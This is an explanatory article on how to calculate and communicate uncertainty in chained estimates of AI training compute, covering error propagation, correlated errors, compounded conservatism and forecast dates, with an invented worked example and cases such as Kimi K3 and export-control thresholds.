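# How to tell policymakers how uncertain a chained AI compute estimate is

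## What a chained compute estimate is and who relies on it

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. A chained compute estimate is a figure that an analyst reaches by multiplying or converting several quantities, each estimated separately. Analysts use these estimates to learn how much compute went into a system or what that compute will make possible. Governments rely on them when they cannot measure compute directly, often because a foreign company has the numbers and has not published them.

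A current case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), according to Moonshot's Kimi blog. Within days President Trump was under pressure to respond to Chinese models that many companies preferred to more powerful but pricier American ones, according to CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). US export controls work by limiting China's compute, so anyone judging their effect would like to know how much K3 took. Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips it used for the main training run, or how much text it trained on, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 noted in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. The article's guess was that Moonshot had thousands of chips equivalent to Nvidia's older Hopper generation and no large supply of the newer Blackwell systems.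 In November, Will DePue reported in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that numerical patterns in K3's published parameters match Blackwell hardware. This supports the idea that Moonshot trained on Blackwell chips but does not prove it. So even the type of chip, which enters near the start of the calculation, is an estimate.

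### The links, in order

Each estimated quantity or conversion in such a calculation is a link. The usual chain has nine of them, and it begins with hardware.

*Chips made or acquired* is the number of AI chips that a company or country has produced, bought, rented or smuggled. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Smuggled chips are harder to count than chips produced, and estimates of them may not be given as a number of chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power, which has to be converted into a number of chips. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip that first shipped in 2022, draws 700 watts. *Estimation*, the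 methods page for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 to include cooling and other losses in the building. If all the chips were H100s and the 1.5 gigawatts covered whole facilities, China would have received about 1.1 million of them. If the figure covered only the chips, it would have received about 2.1 million.

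*Chips in use* is the part of that stock used for the task in question. Some chips sit in warehouses until a building or power connection is ready, some break, and many are used to answer customers' queries and never to train new models.

*Chip speed* is the number of calculations a chip can do each second. Calculations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Makers quote a peak speed in FLOP per second, which depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, so the analyst has to know or guess the number of bits too. Because real stocks mix fast and slow chips, analysts often restate them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is half as fast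 as an H100 and one seventh as fast as Nvidia's current B300. If all 1.5 million Huawei chips were of that type, they would amount to about 750,000 H100-equivalents. With a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each one seventh as fast, Huawei would produce one twenty-eighth as much computing power, which Somala and Bye round to "roughly 25× less".

An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and two stocks with the same H100-equivalent count can differ a good deal in how fast their chips communicate. That difference affects the estimate two links later in the chain.

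*Length of the run* is the time the chips spent training, usually in days or months.

*Share of peak speed achieved*, or utilisation, is the fraction of their quoted speed that the chips sustain in practice. They lose the rest waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

*Total FLOP* is the product of these, and it is what people mean by the size of a training run:

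total FLOP = chips in use × peak FLOP per second × seconds of training × share of peak speed achieved

Epoch AI gives a worked example for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer reported the equivalent of about 2,500 days of work by one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumes a number format, which gives a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 30%. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1×10^21 FLOP, or 81 followed by twenty zeros. The developer supplied only the chip-days and the type of chip.

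Another way to estimate the same number is to count the operations directly, which Epoch AI prefers when the details are public. For a language model, the rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 104 billion according to 华尔街见闻, and the rule counts only those. Each token therefore takes about 6.3×10^11 FLOP. The main run comes to 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained K3 on 16 trillion tokens, and 10^26 if it used 160 trillion. Moonshot has not published the token count, so this method also requires a guess, though perhaps an easier one.

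When even this fails, Epoch AI infers a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates cannot be used as evidence of how compute affects test scores, and Epoch AI advises users to exclude them from such analyses. Anyone who reads a compute figure in a briefing has reason to ask which of the three methods produced it.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the next link, and the first that doesn't concern hardware. It rises when better methods let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, uses an estimate from earlier research of about a threefold gain a year and cites a later estimate of about sixfold. Multiplying compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. A developer who doubles both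 has four times the effective compute, although a count of chips would show only the first doubling. 华尔街见闻 credits K3's design with a training-efficiency gain of nearly 2.5 times, so K3's raw FLOP count, if it were known, would understate Moonshot's effective compute.

*Measured capability* is how well the finished system does on some test. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July researchers from the UK and the US scored K3 at 32.2% on hacking tasks, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. That score is an observation. It becomes a link in the chain when an analyst uses effective compute to predict the score of a model that no outsider has tested or that does not exist yet. Genewein and colleagues regard this conversion as much the harder half of the problem, the other half being the growth of compute.

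A *forecast date* is the day on which a trend, if it continues, reaches some level of capability. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth from better hardware (1.5 times), larger investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times), get 11.25, and round down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year. They warn that the uncertainty in the three factors compounds. If a capability needs a hundred times today's effective compute, it is two years away at tenfold yearly growth and nearly three years away at fivefold.

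Few estimates use every link. Somala and Bye's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia needs only the number of chips and their speed, while a forecast of when AI will be able to do a particular job may start with chip production and end with a date. How much the errors grow depends on the number of links and how uncertain each one is.

### Ranges, orders of magnitude and confidence

A 90% range is an interval that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For example, someone might expect a drive to the airport to take 45 minutes and give a 90% range of 35 to 70 minutes. If the estimator is good at this, about nine in ten such ranges turn out to contain the true value. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Compute estimates are sometimes off by that much, which for the drive would mean taking seven and a half hours instead of 45 minutes.

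Now suppose the driver puts the chance of catching the flight at 80%. That is a likelihood, a statement of how probable something is. A commuter who has driven the road five hundred times might say 80%, and so might a visitor who has glanced once at a map, but the commuter has better evidence. Analytic confidence is a separate rating of how good the evidence behind a likelihood is. The difference shows when new information arrives. A report of roadworks might move the visitor from 80% to 40%, while the commuter, who has sat through roadworks before, moves to 70%.

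Because the links multiply, compute estimators usually state ranges as factors. "±3x" means from a third of the central estimate to three times it, so 10^25 FLOP ±3x runs from about 3×10^24 to 3×10^25. Epoch AI sorts the entries in its database into three grades, "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative", with 90% ranges of ±3x, ±10x and ±31x (1.5 orders of magnitude either way). These names can mislead readers from intelligence work, who may take "Likely" as a probability and "Confident" as a rating of analytic confidence. Both labels describe the width of a range, although a narrow range usually reflects good evidence.

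### Who uses the estimates

Export-control officials decide which chips a foreign buyer may have and in what quantity. In the United States, this is the job of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from evading chip export limits by renting the same chips in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the rule's measure of computing power, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives this threshold and adds that the total may be counted across several linked sites. Choosing such a threshold, and later judging whether it worked, requires an estimate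 of the compute that Chinese companies can reach through all routes combined.

Legislators use estimates of training runs to set compute thresholds, the run sizes (10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, for instance) above which a legal duty applies. Their choice of threshold affects how many developers the law will cover, now and after a few more years of growth. Legislators also have to judge how urgently to respond to a foreign rival. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that in critical areas, especially cybersecurity, it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models trail American ones by six months. This conclusion concerns the last two links in the chain, capability and date, and the committees drew on classified briefings as well as company documents.

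Intelligence analysts often have to work through the chain without the developer's help. They use evidence from shipments, power supplies, published models and sources they cannot name to estimate what a foreign laboratory could have trained and whether restricted chips are getting past export controls. They then decide how confidently to present these estimates to ministers and committees, and what to investigate next.

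Forecasters in universities, companies and think tanks extend the chain into future years, and their results reach officials as advice. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow its most advanced AI development without losing much because it has about nine times China's compute. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate that strict enforcement of controls would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times.

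These estimates and Somala and Bye's factor of 25 differ partly because they count different things. Somala and Bye compare one year's output of two chip companies. Goujon and Reynolds compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can access, including American chips. An official who receives only the ratio cannot tell which comparison it came from.

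### Four ways to report the uncertainty

People who write for governments disagree about how to present such an estimate. Some favour numbers, with a 90% range around the central figure and a percentage probability for any statement that matters to the decision. Others favour standard terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely", each tied to an agreed range of probabilities, along with a separate rating of analytic confidence. Some would give the decision-maker only the best available figure and leave the spread to the supporting technical papers. Others would replace the headline estimate with a few distinct scenarios and the compute that goes with each.

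## How errors combine along a chain

All four ways of reporting start from a central figure and some idea of how far off it might be. The central figure is the product of the best guesses for each link. The possible error is harder to work out because mistakes in different links partly cancel, and how much they cancel depends on whether they share a cause.

### Independent errors

If two links each have a 90% range of ±3x and both guesses are a third of the truth, the product is too low by a factor of nine. But that takes two large mistakes in the same direction. Half the time, one guess will be too high and the other too low, so the mistakes will offset each other.

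The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so on a log scale the errors in the links add up. If the errors are independent, meaning that the error in one link gives no clue to the error in another, their variances add too. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the usual measure of spread. The standard deviation of the total is therefore the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations of the links. Engineers call this adding in quadrature. For example, standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to 5, whereas simple addition would give 7.

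If the uncertainty about each link forms a bell curve on the log scale (a lognormal distribution), the 90% ranges obey the same rule. Write k₁, k₂ and so on for the factors in "±kx", and K for the factor that belongs to the product:

ln K = √[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …]

If the errors are independent, two links that are each uncertain by ±3x give a combined uncertainty of ±4.7x. Five such links give about ±12x, because the squares of the log errors add, which makes the combined factor 3 to the power √5. If all five guesses are instead off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 3 to the power 5, or 243.

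The lognormal shape suits numbers of chips, days and speeds because they cannot fall below zero and people tend to get them wrong by a factor, such as two. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, apply it to the failure rates of aerospace components and call k the "error factor". Where the shape fits badly, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each link from its range, multiplies the values, repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results.

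### The specimen estimate

The following case is invented, and no real developer stands behind it. An analyst wants to know the size of a training run at a foreign company that publishes nothing about its hardware. Call the result the specimen estimate:

48,000 chips × 30% of them in the run × 100 days × 10^15 FLOP per second × 40% utilisation = 5×10^25 FLOP

(The 100 days go in as 8.64 million seconds.) The analyst gives each link a 90% range.

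| Link | Central value | 90% range | Share of the variance | Band for the result if this link were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the company has | 48,000 | ±3x (16,000 to 144,000) | 35% | ±4.5x |
| Share of them in the run | 30% | ±3x (10% to 90%) | 35% | ±4.5x |
| Length of the run | 100 days | ±2x (50 to 200) | 14% | ±5.6x |
| Chip type and number format | 10^15 FLOP per second | ±2x (5×10^14 to 2×10^15) | 14% | ±5.6x |
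| Utilisation | 40% | ±1.3x (31% to 52%) | 2% | ±6.3x |

The first two ranges are wide because outsiders can rarely count a company's chips and almost never see how it divides them. The range for chip type and number format matches a real case, MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers did not report the number format or whether the run used the chip's specialised circuits for AI arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four, which is the distance from the bottom to the top of a ±2x range. The range for utilisation is close to the typical one for large runs.

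The five ranges combine in quadrature to ±6.4x, which is between the widths of the two narrower grades in Epoch AI's database. The 90% range for the run is 8×10^24 to 3×10^26 FLOP.

To find the chance that the run exceeds a compute threshold of 10^26, the analyst goes back to the log scale. About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so one standard deviation here is ln 6.4 ÷ 1.645, or 1.13. The threshold is twice the central estimate, so it is ln 2 ÷ 1.13, or 0.61, standard deviations above the centre. The share of a bell curve above that point is 27%, which is the chance that the run exceeds the threshold. The same steps give a 92% chance that the run exceeds 10^25.

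In the table, the lognormal curve for the share of chips in the run puts nearly 4% of its probability on values above 100%, which are impossible. Cutting off that tail in a simulation would narrow the result slightly.

The fourth column of the table matters most to anyone deciding what to investigate next. Because the rule adds squares, the widest links contribute most of the variance. The two chip links together account for 70% of it, and utilisation accounts for 2%. An analyst could easily spend a week on utilisation, but even perfect knowledge of it would only narrow the band from ±6.4x to ±6.3x. This kind of breakdown is an explicit aim of *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), which the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote for its own risk assessors.

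Knowing how many chips were in the run would replace the first two links and cut the band to ±2.8x. If the number turned out to be the expected 14,400, the 90% range would be 1.8×10^25 to 1.4×10^26, and the chance of exceeding 10^26 would fall from 27% to 13%. A better count of all the chips the company owns would help much less, leaving the band at ±4.5x. Analysts could estimate the number in the run from electricity use. With Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling, 14,400 H100s would draw about 20 megawatts. Identifying the data centre that hosted the run, and roughly how much power it used, would therefore narrow the estimate more than tracing another ten thousand smuggled chips.

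### Errors that move together

The ±6.4x is correct only if the links' errors are independent, but the links of a real estimate often share a source. If the analyst's picture of the company comes mainly from one informant who exaggerates, the number of chips, the share of them used in the run and the length of the run will all come out too high. Correlation measures how strongly two errors tend to rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means they have no such tendency and 1 means they always do.

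If the errors in all five links have a correlation of 1, none of them cancel. The factors multiply, 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1.3, and the band becomes ±47x, or 1×10^24 to 2×10^27 FLOP. The central estimate does not change. The chance that the run exceeds 10^26 rises from 27% to 38%, and the chance that it exceeds 10^25 falls from 92% to 75%. Both move towards 50% because the estimate is less certain than it seemed.

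The same thing happens with cost estimates. The *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*, published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates the cost of a fleet of 32 drones. A correlation of 0.9 between related parts barely changed the middle of the distribution ($2.612 billion against $2.611 billion) but raised the 80th percentile by $24 million. GAO advises that "correlation should never be ignored." When analysts have no data on it, they can use a default of 0.3, which GAO takes from a handbook by the US Defense Department and NASA. Applying that default to every pair of links in the specimen estimate gives ±14x and a 33% chance of exceeding 10^26.

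Nobody has measured whether 0.3 is the right correlation for AI compute. An analyst without evidence may use zero because it makes the sum easy. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, lists this among the common myths of risk analysis, because a lack of evidence about dependence does not justify assuming that there is none. The report also warns that even small correlations can matter a great deal at the ends of a distribution. Legal thresholds often lie there.

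Correlation can also narrow a band. A company with few chips will probably put a larger share of them into its main run, so an overestimate of the stock tends to go with an underestimate of the share. A correlation of −0.5 between those two links, with the others independent, would narrow the specimen estimate to ±4.5x. Errors can also partly cancel when chip counts start from electricity. Newer chips usually draw more power each, so an analyst who wrongly assumes older chips will count too many and rate each one too slow. Because correlation can widen or narrow the band, the honest approach is to calculate the independent and fully correlated cases, then argue about where between them the true width lies, or whether it is below both if the negative correlations look strong.

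### Multiplying single figures

Multiplying the central values and passing on only the product can be badly misleading, as an example from astronomy shows. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem bound to exist, yet astronomers see no sign of them. The usual argument multiplies factors such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of habitable planets with life. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy version with nine factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2.

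Multiplying nine factors, each with a middle value of 0.1, gives a one-in-a-billion chance that a civilisation arises at any given star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average. The probability of an empty galaxy is then 3.7×10^-44, so an empty sky looks like a paradox. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, many times over, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws.

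The two answers differ because the first treats every factor as known. Each factor has a 10% chance of falling below 0.02, so with nine factors there is a 61% chance that at least one does. One very small factor shrinks the whole product, and no other factor can rise above 0.2 to make up for it. Half of all draws give less than about one in 11 billion, whereas multiplying the middle values gives one in a billion.

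An official who receives the specimen estimate as "5×10^25 FLOP" and compares it with a threshold of 10^26 will conclude that the run is below the threshold. The single figure omits the 27% chance that the run is above it. Small errors in every link could make the official's conclusion wrong. If all five links were 15% above their central values, the run would pass 10^26. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), which examined combinations of eight parameters, similarly found that the combinations that would resolve the paradox form a continuum, with no distinct clusters. The error gets worse when one analyst's single figure becomes another's starting point, as in the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons, which based further judgements on uncertain ones.

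### Multiplying the upper ends

If an official asks for the worst case, multiplying the top of each range can give a total that is far less likely to be exceeded than any single input. Here the tops are 144,000 chips, 90% of them in the run, 200 days, 2×10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 52% utilisation, each with a 5% chance of being exceeded. Their product is 2.3×10^27 FLOP. If the links are independent, the chance that the run was that large is about one in 3,000. The total with a 5% chance of being exceeded is 3×10^26 FLOP, about a seventh as large.

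Risk analysts call this compounded conservatism. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, found it in American rules for cleaning up toxic waste sites. The EPA had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed at a site should face a cancer risk above its goal. But under its guidance, assessors combined cautious assumptions, which led to clean-ups far stricter than that decision required.

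*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) explains that multiplying several independent inputs, each at the same high percentile p, gives a result at a higher percentile p′. In the specimen estimate, p is 95 and p′ is 99.97. The gap depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties, and p. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) found that the gap was large in some cases and small in others. It is small when one link is much more uncertain than the others. For example, multiplying the ranges of a ±10x link and a ±1.1x link gives ±11x, while combining them in quadrature gives about ±10x. There is no gap if the errors are fully correlated, because the product of the upper ends is then the true upper end. The same problem occurs when estimates are added. GAO cites research in which budgeting every programme in a portfolio at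 its 80th percentile put the whole portfolio above its 95th.

Multiplying the upper ends is still useful as a quick check. The EPA's principles allow an assessor to skip the full analysis when a deliberate overestimate falls clearly below the level of concern. If the only threshold that mattered were 10^28 FLOP, the analyst could multiply the upper ends, get 2.3×10^27 FLOP and skip the full analysis.

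### Median, mean and most likely value

"Best estimate" can mean the median, the mean or the mode. The median has half the probability on either side of it. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability. The mode is the most likely value, at the peak of the curve. These coincide on a symmetric bell curve, but a lognormal curve drawn on an ordinary scale has a long right tail that pulls the mean upwards. For the specimen estimate, the mode is 1.4×10^25 FLOP, the median 5×10^25 and the mean about 9.4×10^25. So the "best estimate" could be just above the common 10^25 threshold or just below the 10^26 one, depending on which number the analyst means.

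The gap between the mean and the median grows quickly with the width of the band. If σ is the standard deviation on the natural-log scale, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. The mean is therefore 1.25 times the median at ±3x, 2.7 times at ±10x, and 15 times at the ±47x of the fully correlated case. Sandberg and colleagues found an extreme gap when they moved from their toy model to published estimates. They drew each factor at random from those estimates and multiplied the draws, which gave a mean of 53 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 100.

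The mean and the median are both valid, but they suit different questions. Someone adding up the compute of many developers needs means, because means can be summed, unlike medians. Twenty developers like the specimen would have an expected total of 1.9×10^27 FLOP, nearly twice the sum of their medians. Someone asking whether one run is more likely than not to exceed a threshold needs the median. If an analyst multiplies an average for one link by a most likely value for the next, the product is not the mean, median or most likely value of the result.

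Britton and colleagues describe a subtler mistake, in which an engineer receives a single figure, assumes it is the mean, and widens the range to be safe. Widening the range while keeping the mean fixed lowers the median. If the specimen's 5×10^25 were a mean, the median would be 4×10^25 at ±3x and 2×10^25 at ±9x, so admitting more uncertainty would make the run look smaller. They advise treating the figure as the median and widening the range around it.

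### Growth rates and dates

A forecast adds a growth rate to the chain, and unlike errors in the other links, an error in the growth rate compounds every year. Suppose effective compute grows by somewhere between 2x and 6x a year. After one year the uncertainty is modest, a factor of about 1.7 either side of a centre of 3.5x. After four years the low rate has multiplied effective compute by 16 and the high rate by 1,296, a factor of 9 either side of a centre of 144x.

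An analyst who misjudges the underlying growth rate is wrong in the same direction every year, so the errors do not cancel. If each year's rate varied independently, the errors would combine in quadrature and four years would give only ±3x. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, threefold and sixfold, which give gains of 81 and 1,296 times over four years.

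Converting compute into a date makes large errors look small. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it takes ln M ÷ ln g years to grow by a factor M, so an error of a factor k in today's level moves the date by ln k ÷ ln g years. At growth of 12x a year, close to the 11.25 that Genewein and colleagues get before rounding, a tenfold error in effective compute moves the date by about 11 months. The specimen's ±6.4x error moves it by about nine months either way, and its ±47x error by about a year and a half.

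An error in estimated compute that leaves an official unable to say whether a company has crossed a legal threshold may hardly matter to someone planning for a capability expected in the early 2030s. If compute grows 12x a year, a tenfold error moves the forecast date by about 11 months. At 3x a year, the same error moves it by 25 months. Conversely, at 12x a year, a forecaster who moves a date by one year changes the compute behind it by a factor of twelve.

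An error in the growth rate shifts a forecast date more the further away the target is, while an error in today's level of effective compute shifts it by the same amount at any distance. If a capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, it arrives in 2.8 years at 12x growth a year, 3.9 years at 6x and 6.3 years at 3x. The 1,000 is itself a guess. If it could be too high or too low by a factor of 100, that alone moves the date by 22 months in either direction at 12x a year. The starting level is therefore often the smallest source of error in the date.

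### What the band leaves out

Everything so far assumes that the range for each link is accurate, but such ranges are usually too narrow. Britton and colleagues warn that experts asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile are likely to give something closer to the 25th and 75th. GAO cites studies in which experts captured at best 70% of the possible range, and describes a correction that treats their minimum and maximum as the 15th and 85th percentiles. If the specimen's ranges were as narrow as GAO's correction assumes, each ±3x would really be ±5.7x and the result would be ±19x, even with independent links. If they were as narrow as Britton and colleagues warn, the result would be ±92x, and the estimate would rule out very little.

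Definitions can also shift the whole range. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP to match how chipmakers quote speeds. An analyst who counts operations directly and treats that step as one FLOP will estimate half as much compute for the same run.

The chain itself may also be wrong. The EPA's principles separate uncertainty about the numbers in a model from uncertainty about the model, which includes oversimplification, a wrong structure and the use of one quantity as a stand-in for another. A 90% range covers only uncertainty about the numbers. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. A forecaster who fits one trend and puts a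 range around it covers only the case where progress continues at current rates.

The specimen estimate has the same weakness. Its formula covers one run on the company's own chips. Suppose the company had instead started from another developer's published model, which took 8×10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI counts the compute of such a base model towards the total, so the company would have needed only 2×10^25 FLOP of its own to pass 10^26. The chance that it used that much is 79%. An analyst who sees a 20% chance that the company started this way can combine the two cases to get a 37% overall chance of passing 10^26 (80% of 27% plus 20% of 79%). The 20% is based on judgement about how the company works rather than on measurement, and a reader who gets only the 37% cannot see that.

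## How wide the bands are in current AI forecasts

The example estimate uses invented ranges, but analysts have published real ones for nearly every link in the chain. However, they sometimes give a range for one link and then use only a single figure from it to calculate the next.

### Training compute

Epoch AI prefers counting operations to working from hardware because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token combines the two passes of training. The forward pass, which runs the model, takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. For the original transformer, the 2017 Google model whose design most language models still follow, Epoch AI adds up the layers and gets 3.1×10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Multiplying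 by three to include the backward pass, then by 25,000 tokens per step and 300,000 steps, gives 7×10^18 FLOP, about a seven-millionth of the specimen estimate. This calculation left little room for error because the developers had published every input.

The fallback, inferring compute from test scores, takes more steps. For each of many benchmark tests, Epoch AI fits a curve relating scores to training compute, then uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed compute of a model from its scores. A developer with better methods gets the same score from less compute, so the estimate depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is a later link in the chain. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI used only comparison models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient.

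Epoch AI assigns its three grades based on how much the analyst had to assume. The last two columns of this table show each grade's range for a run with the specimen's central estimate of 5×10^25 FLOP.

| Grade | 90% range | What earns it | Chance the run exceeds 10^25 | Chance it exceeds 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3x | The developer reported the figure or every input to it, or the analyst guessed only something narrow, such as utilisation | 99% | 15% |
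| Likely | ±10x | Some details were ambiguous, as with MedBERT's number format | 87% | 31% |
| Speculative | ±31x | The estimate rests almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 78% | 37% |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example of a Speculative entry. It estimated the length of the run and the hardware from second-hand reports. The specimen would probably get the same grade, since its developer reported nothing, yet its five links combine to only ±6.4x. Epoch's rule of thumb for Speculative entries gives a wider band than that. The extra caution may be justified, because GAO's correction for narrow expert ranges widened the specimen's band to ±19x.

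Each database entry has one grade, which describes the most uncertain of three quantities: training compute, number of parameters and size of the training data. An entry might be graded "Speculative" even if the developer published its exact compute, because nobody knows how much text it used. An official who quotes a compute figure with its grade may therefore be giving a range that is too wide.

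### Counting the models above a threshold

Legislators choosing a compute threshold want to know how many models it will cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts this for "notable" models, which are highly cited, widely used, expensive, state of the art or historically important. It first projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that compute is distributed across the year's other models as it has been in the past, with a few near the largest run and many far below it.

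Extending past trends gives about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off and only one or two developers keep spending at the top level, gives about 10 by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. An aggressive scenario, in which the largest chip cluster costs about a trillion dollars by 2030, gives about 80 and 528. The aggressive count is about eight times the conservative one for 2027 and nine times for 2030.

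These scenarios are not a 90% range. Each has its own 80% interval, but that covers only the three inputs that Epoch AI kept the same across scenarios. The other three (investment, the total number of models and the number near the largest run) all move in the same direction in each extreme scenario. If they were independent, this combination would be much less likely than any one extreme value, as with the product of the specimen's upper ends. But investment and the number of well-funded developers probably rise together, which makes the combination more plausible. Epoch AI also checked the totals and reduced the investment figures in the median and aggressive scenarios, which had implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030.

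The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that counted each released version would cover more models. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds far below the largest training runs, the number of published models could easily be four times its projection. The projection also leaves out models that developers keep secret.

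### Algorithmic efficiency

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary more than estimates of chip speed or utilisation. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues put the gain at about 3x a year but did not rule out values from 2x to 6x. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated about 6x. By August 2026, estimates cited in the research literature ranged from 3x to 60x.

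Forecast dates depend heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Genewein and colleagues put the combined growth in compute from hardware and investment at 3.75x a year. With that growth, effective compute takes 3.4 years to increase a thousandfold if algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, 2.2 years if it grows 6x a year, and 1.3 years if it grows 60x a year.

Part of the spread comes from definitions. Anyone who estimates the compute needed for a given capability must first choose how to measure capability. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, makes this point in a note to its August 2026 forecast and adds that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught." For example, if a new method improves a model's mathematics but not its text prediction, an analyst who measures capability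 by text prediction will miss a gain that mathematics tests would show.

The analyst also has to decide which compute to include. Developers usually train a model further after its main run, and Epoch AI records compute for this fine-tuning separately. If the extra training raises the model's scores but the analyst leaves out its compute, the improvement looks like better efficiency. Multiplying that efficiency figure by a compute total that includes the extra training then counts the training twice. Figures of 3x and 6x in two briefings may therefore measure different things, and an official can't safely use either in a chain without knowing what it measures.

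### Measured capability

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In November 2026 it moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives each AI model a probability distribution over possible scores. This distribution can reflect noise and gaps in the test results, but not how well the tests stand in for real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied for first on the index, but when Epoch AI graded them by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

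The evaluation group METR (2026) uses a unit that is easier to picture, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each, and fits a curve to how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the longest of any model in March 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model was near the limit of what METR's test could measure. METR had few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so it could hardly distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. If horizons double every four months, the interval runs from about five months of progress below the 12-hour estimate to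 about ten months above it.

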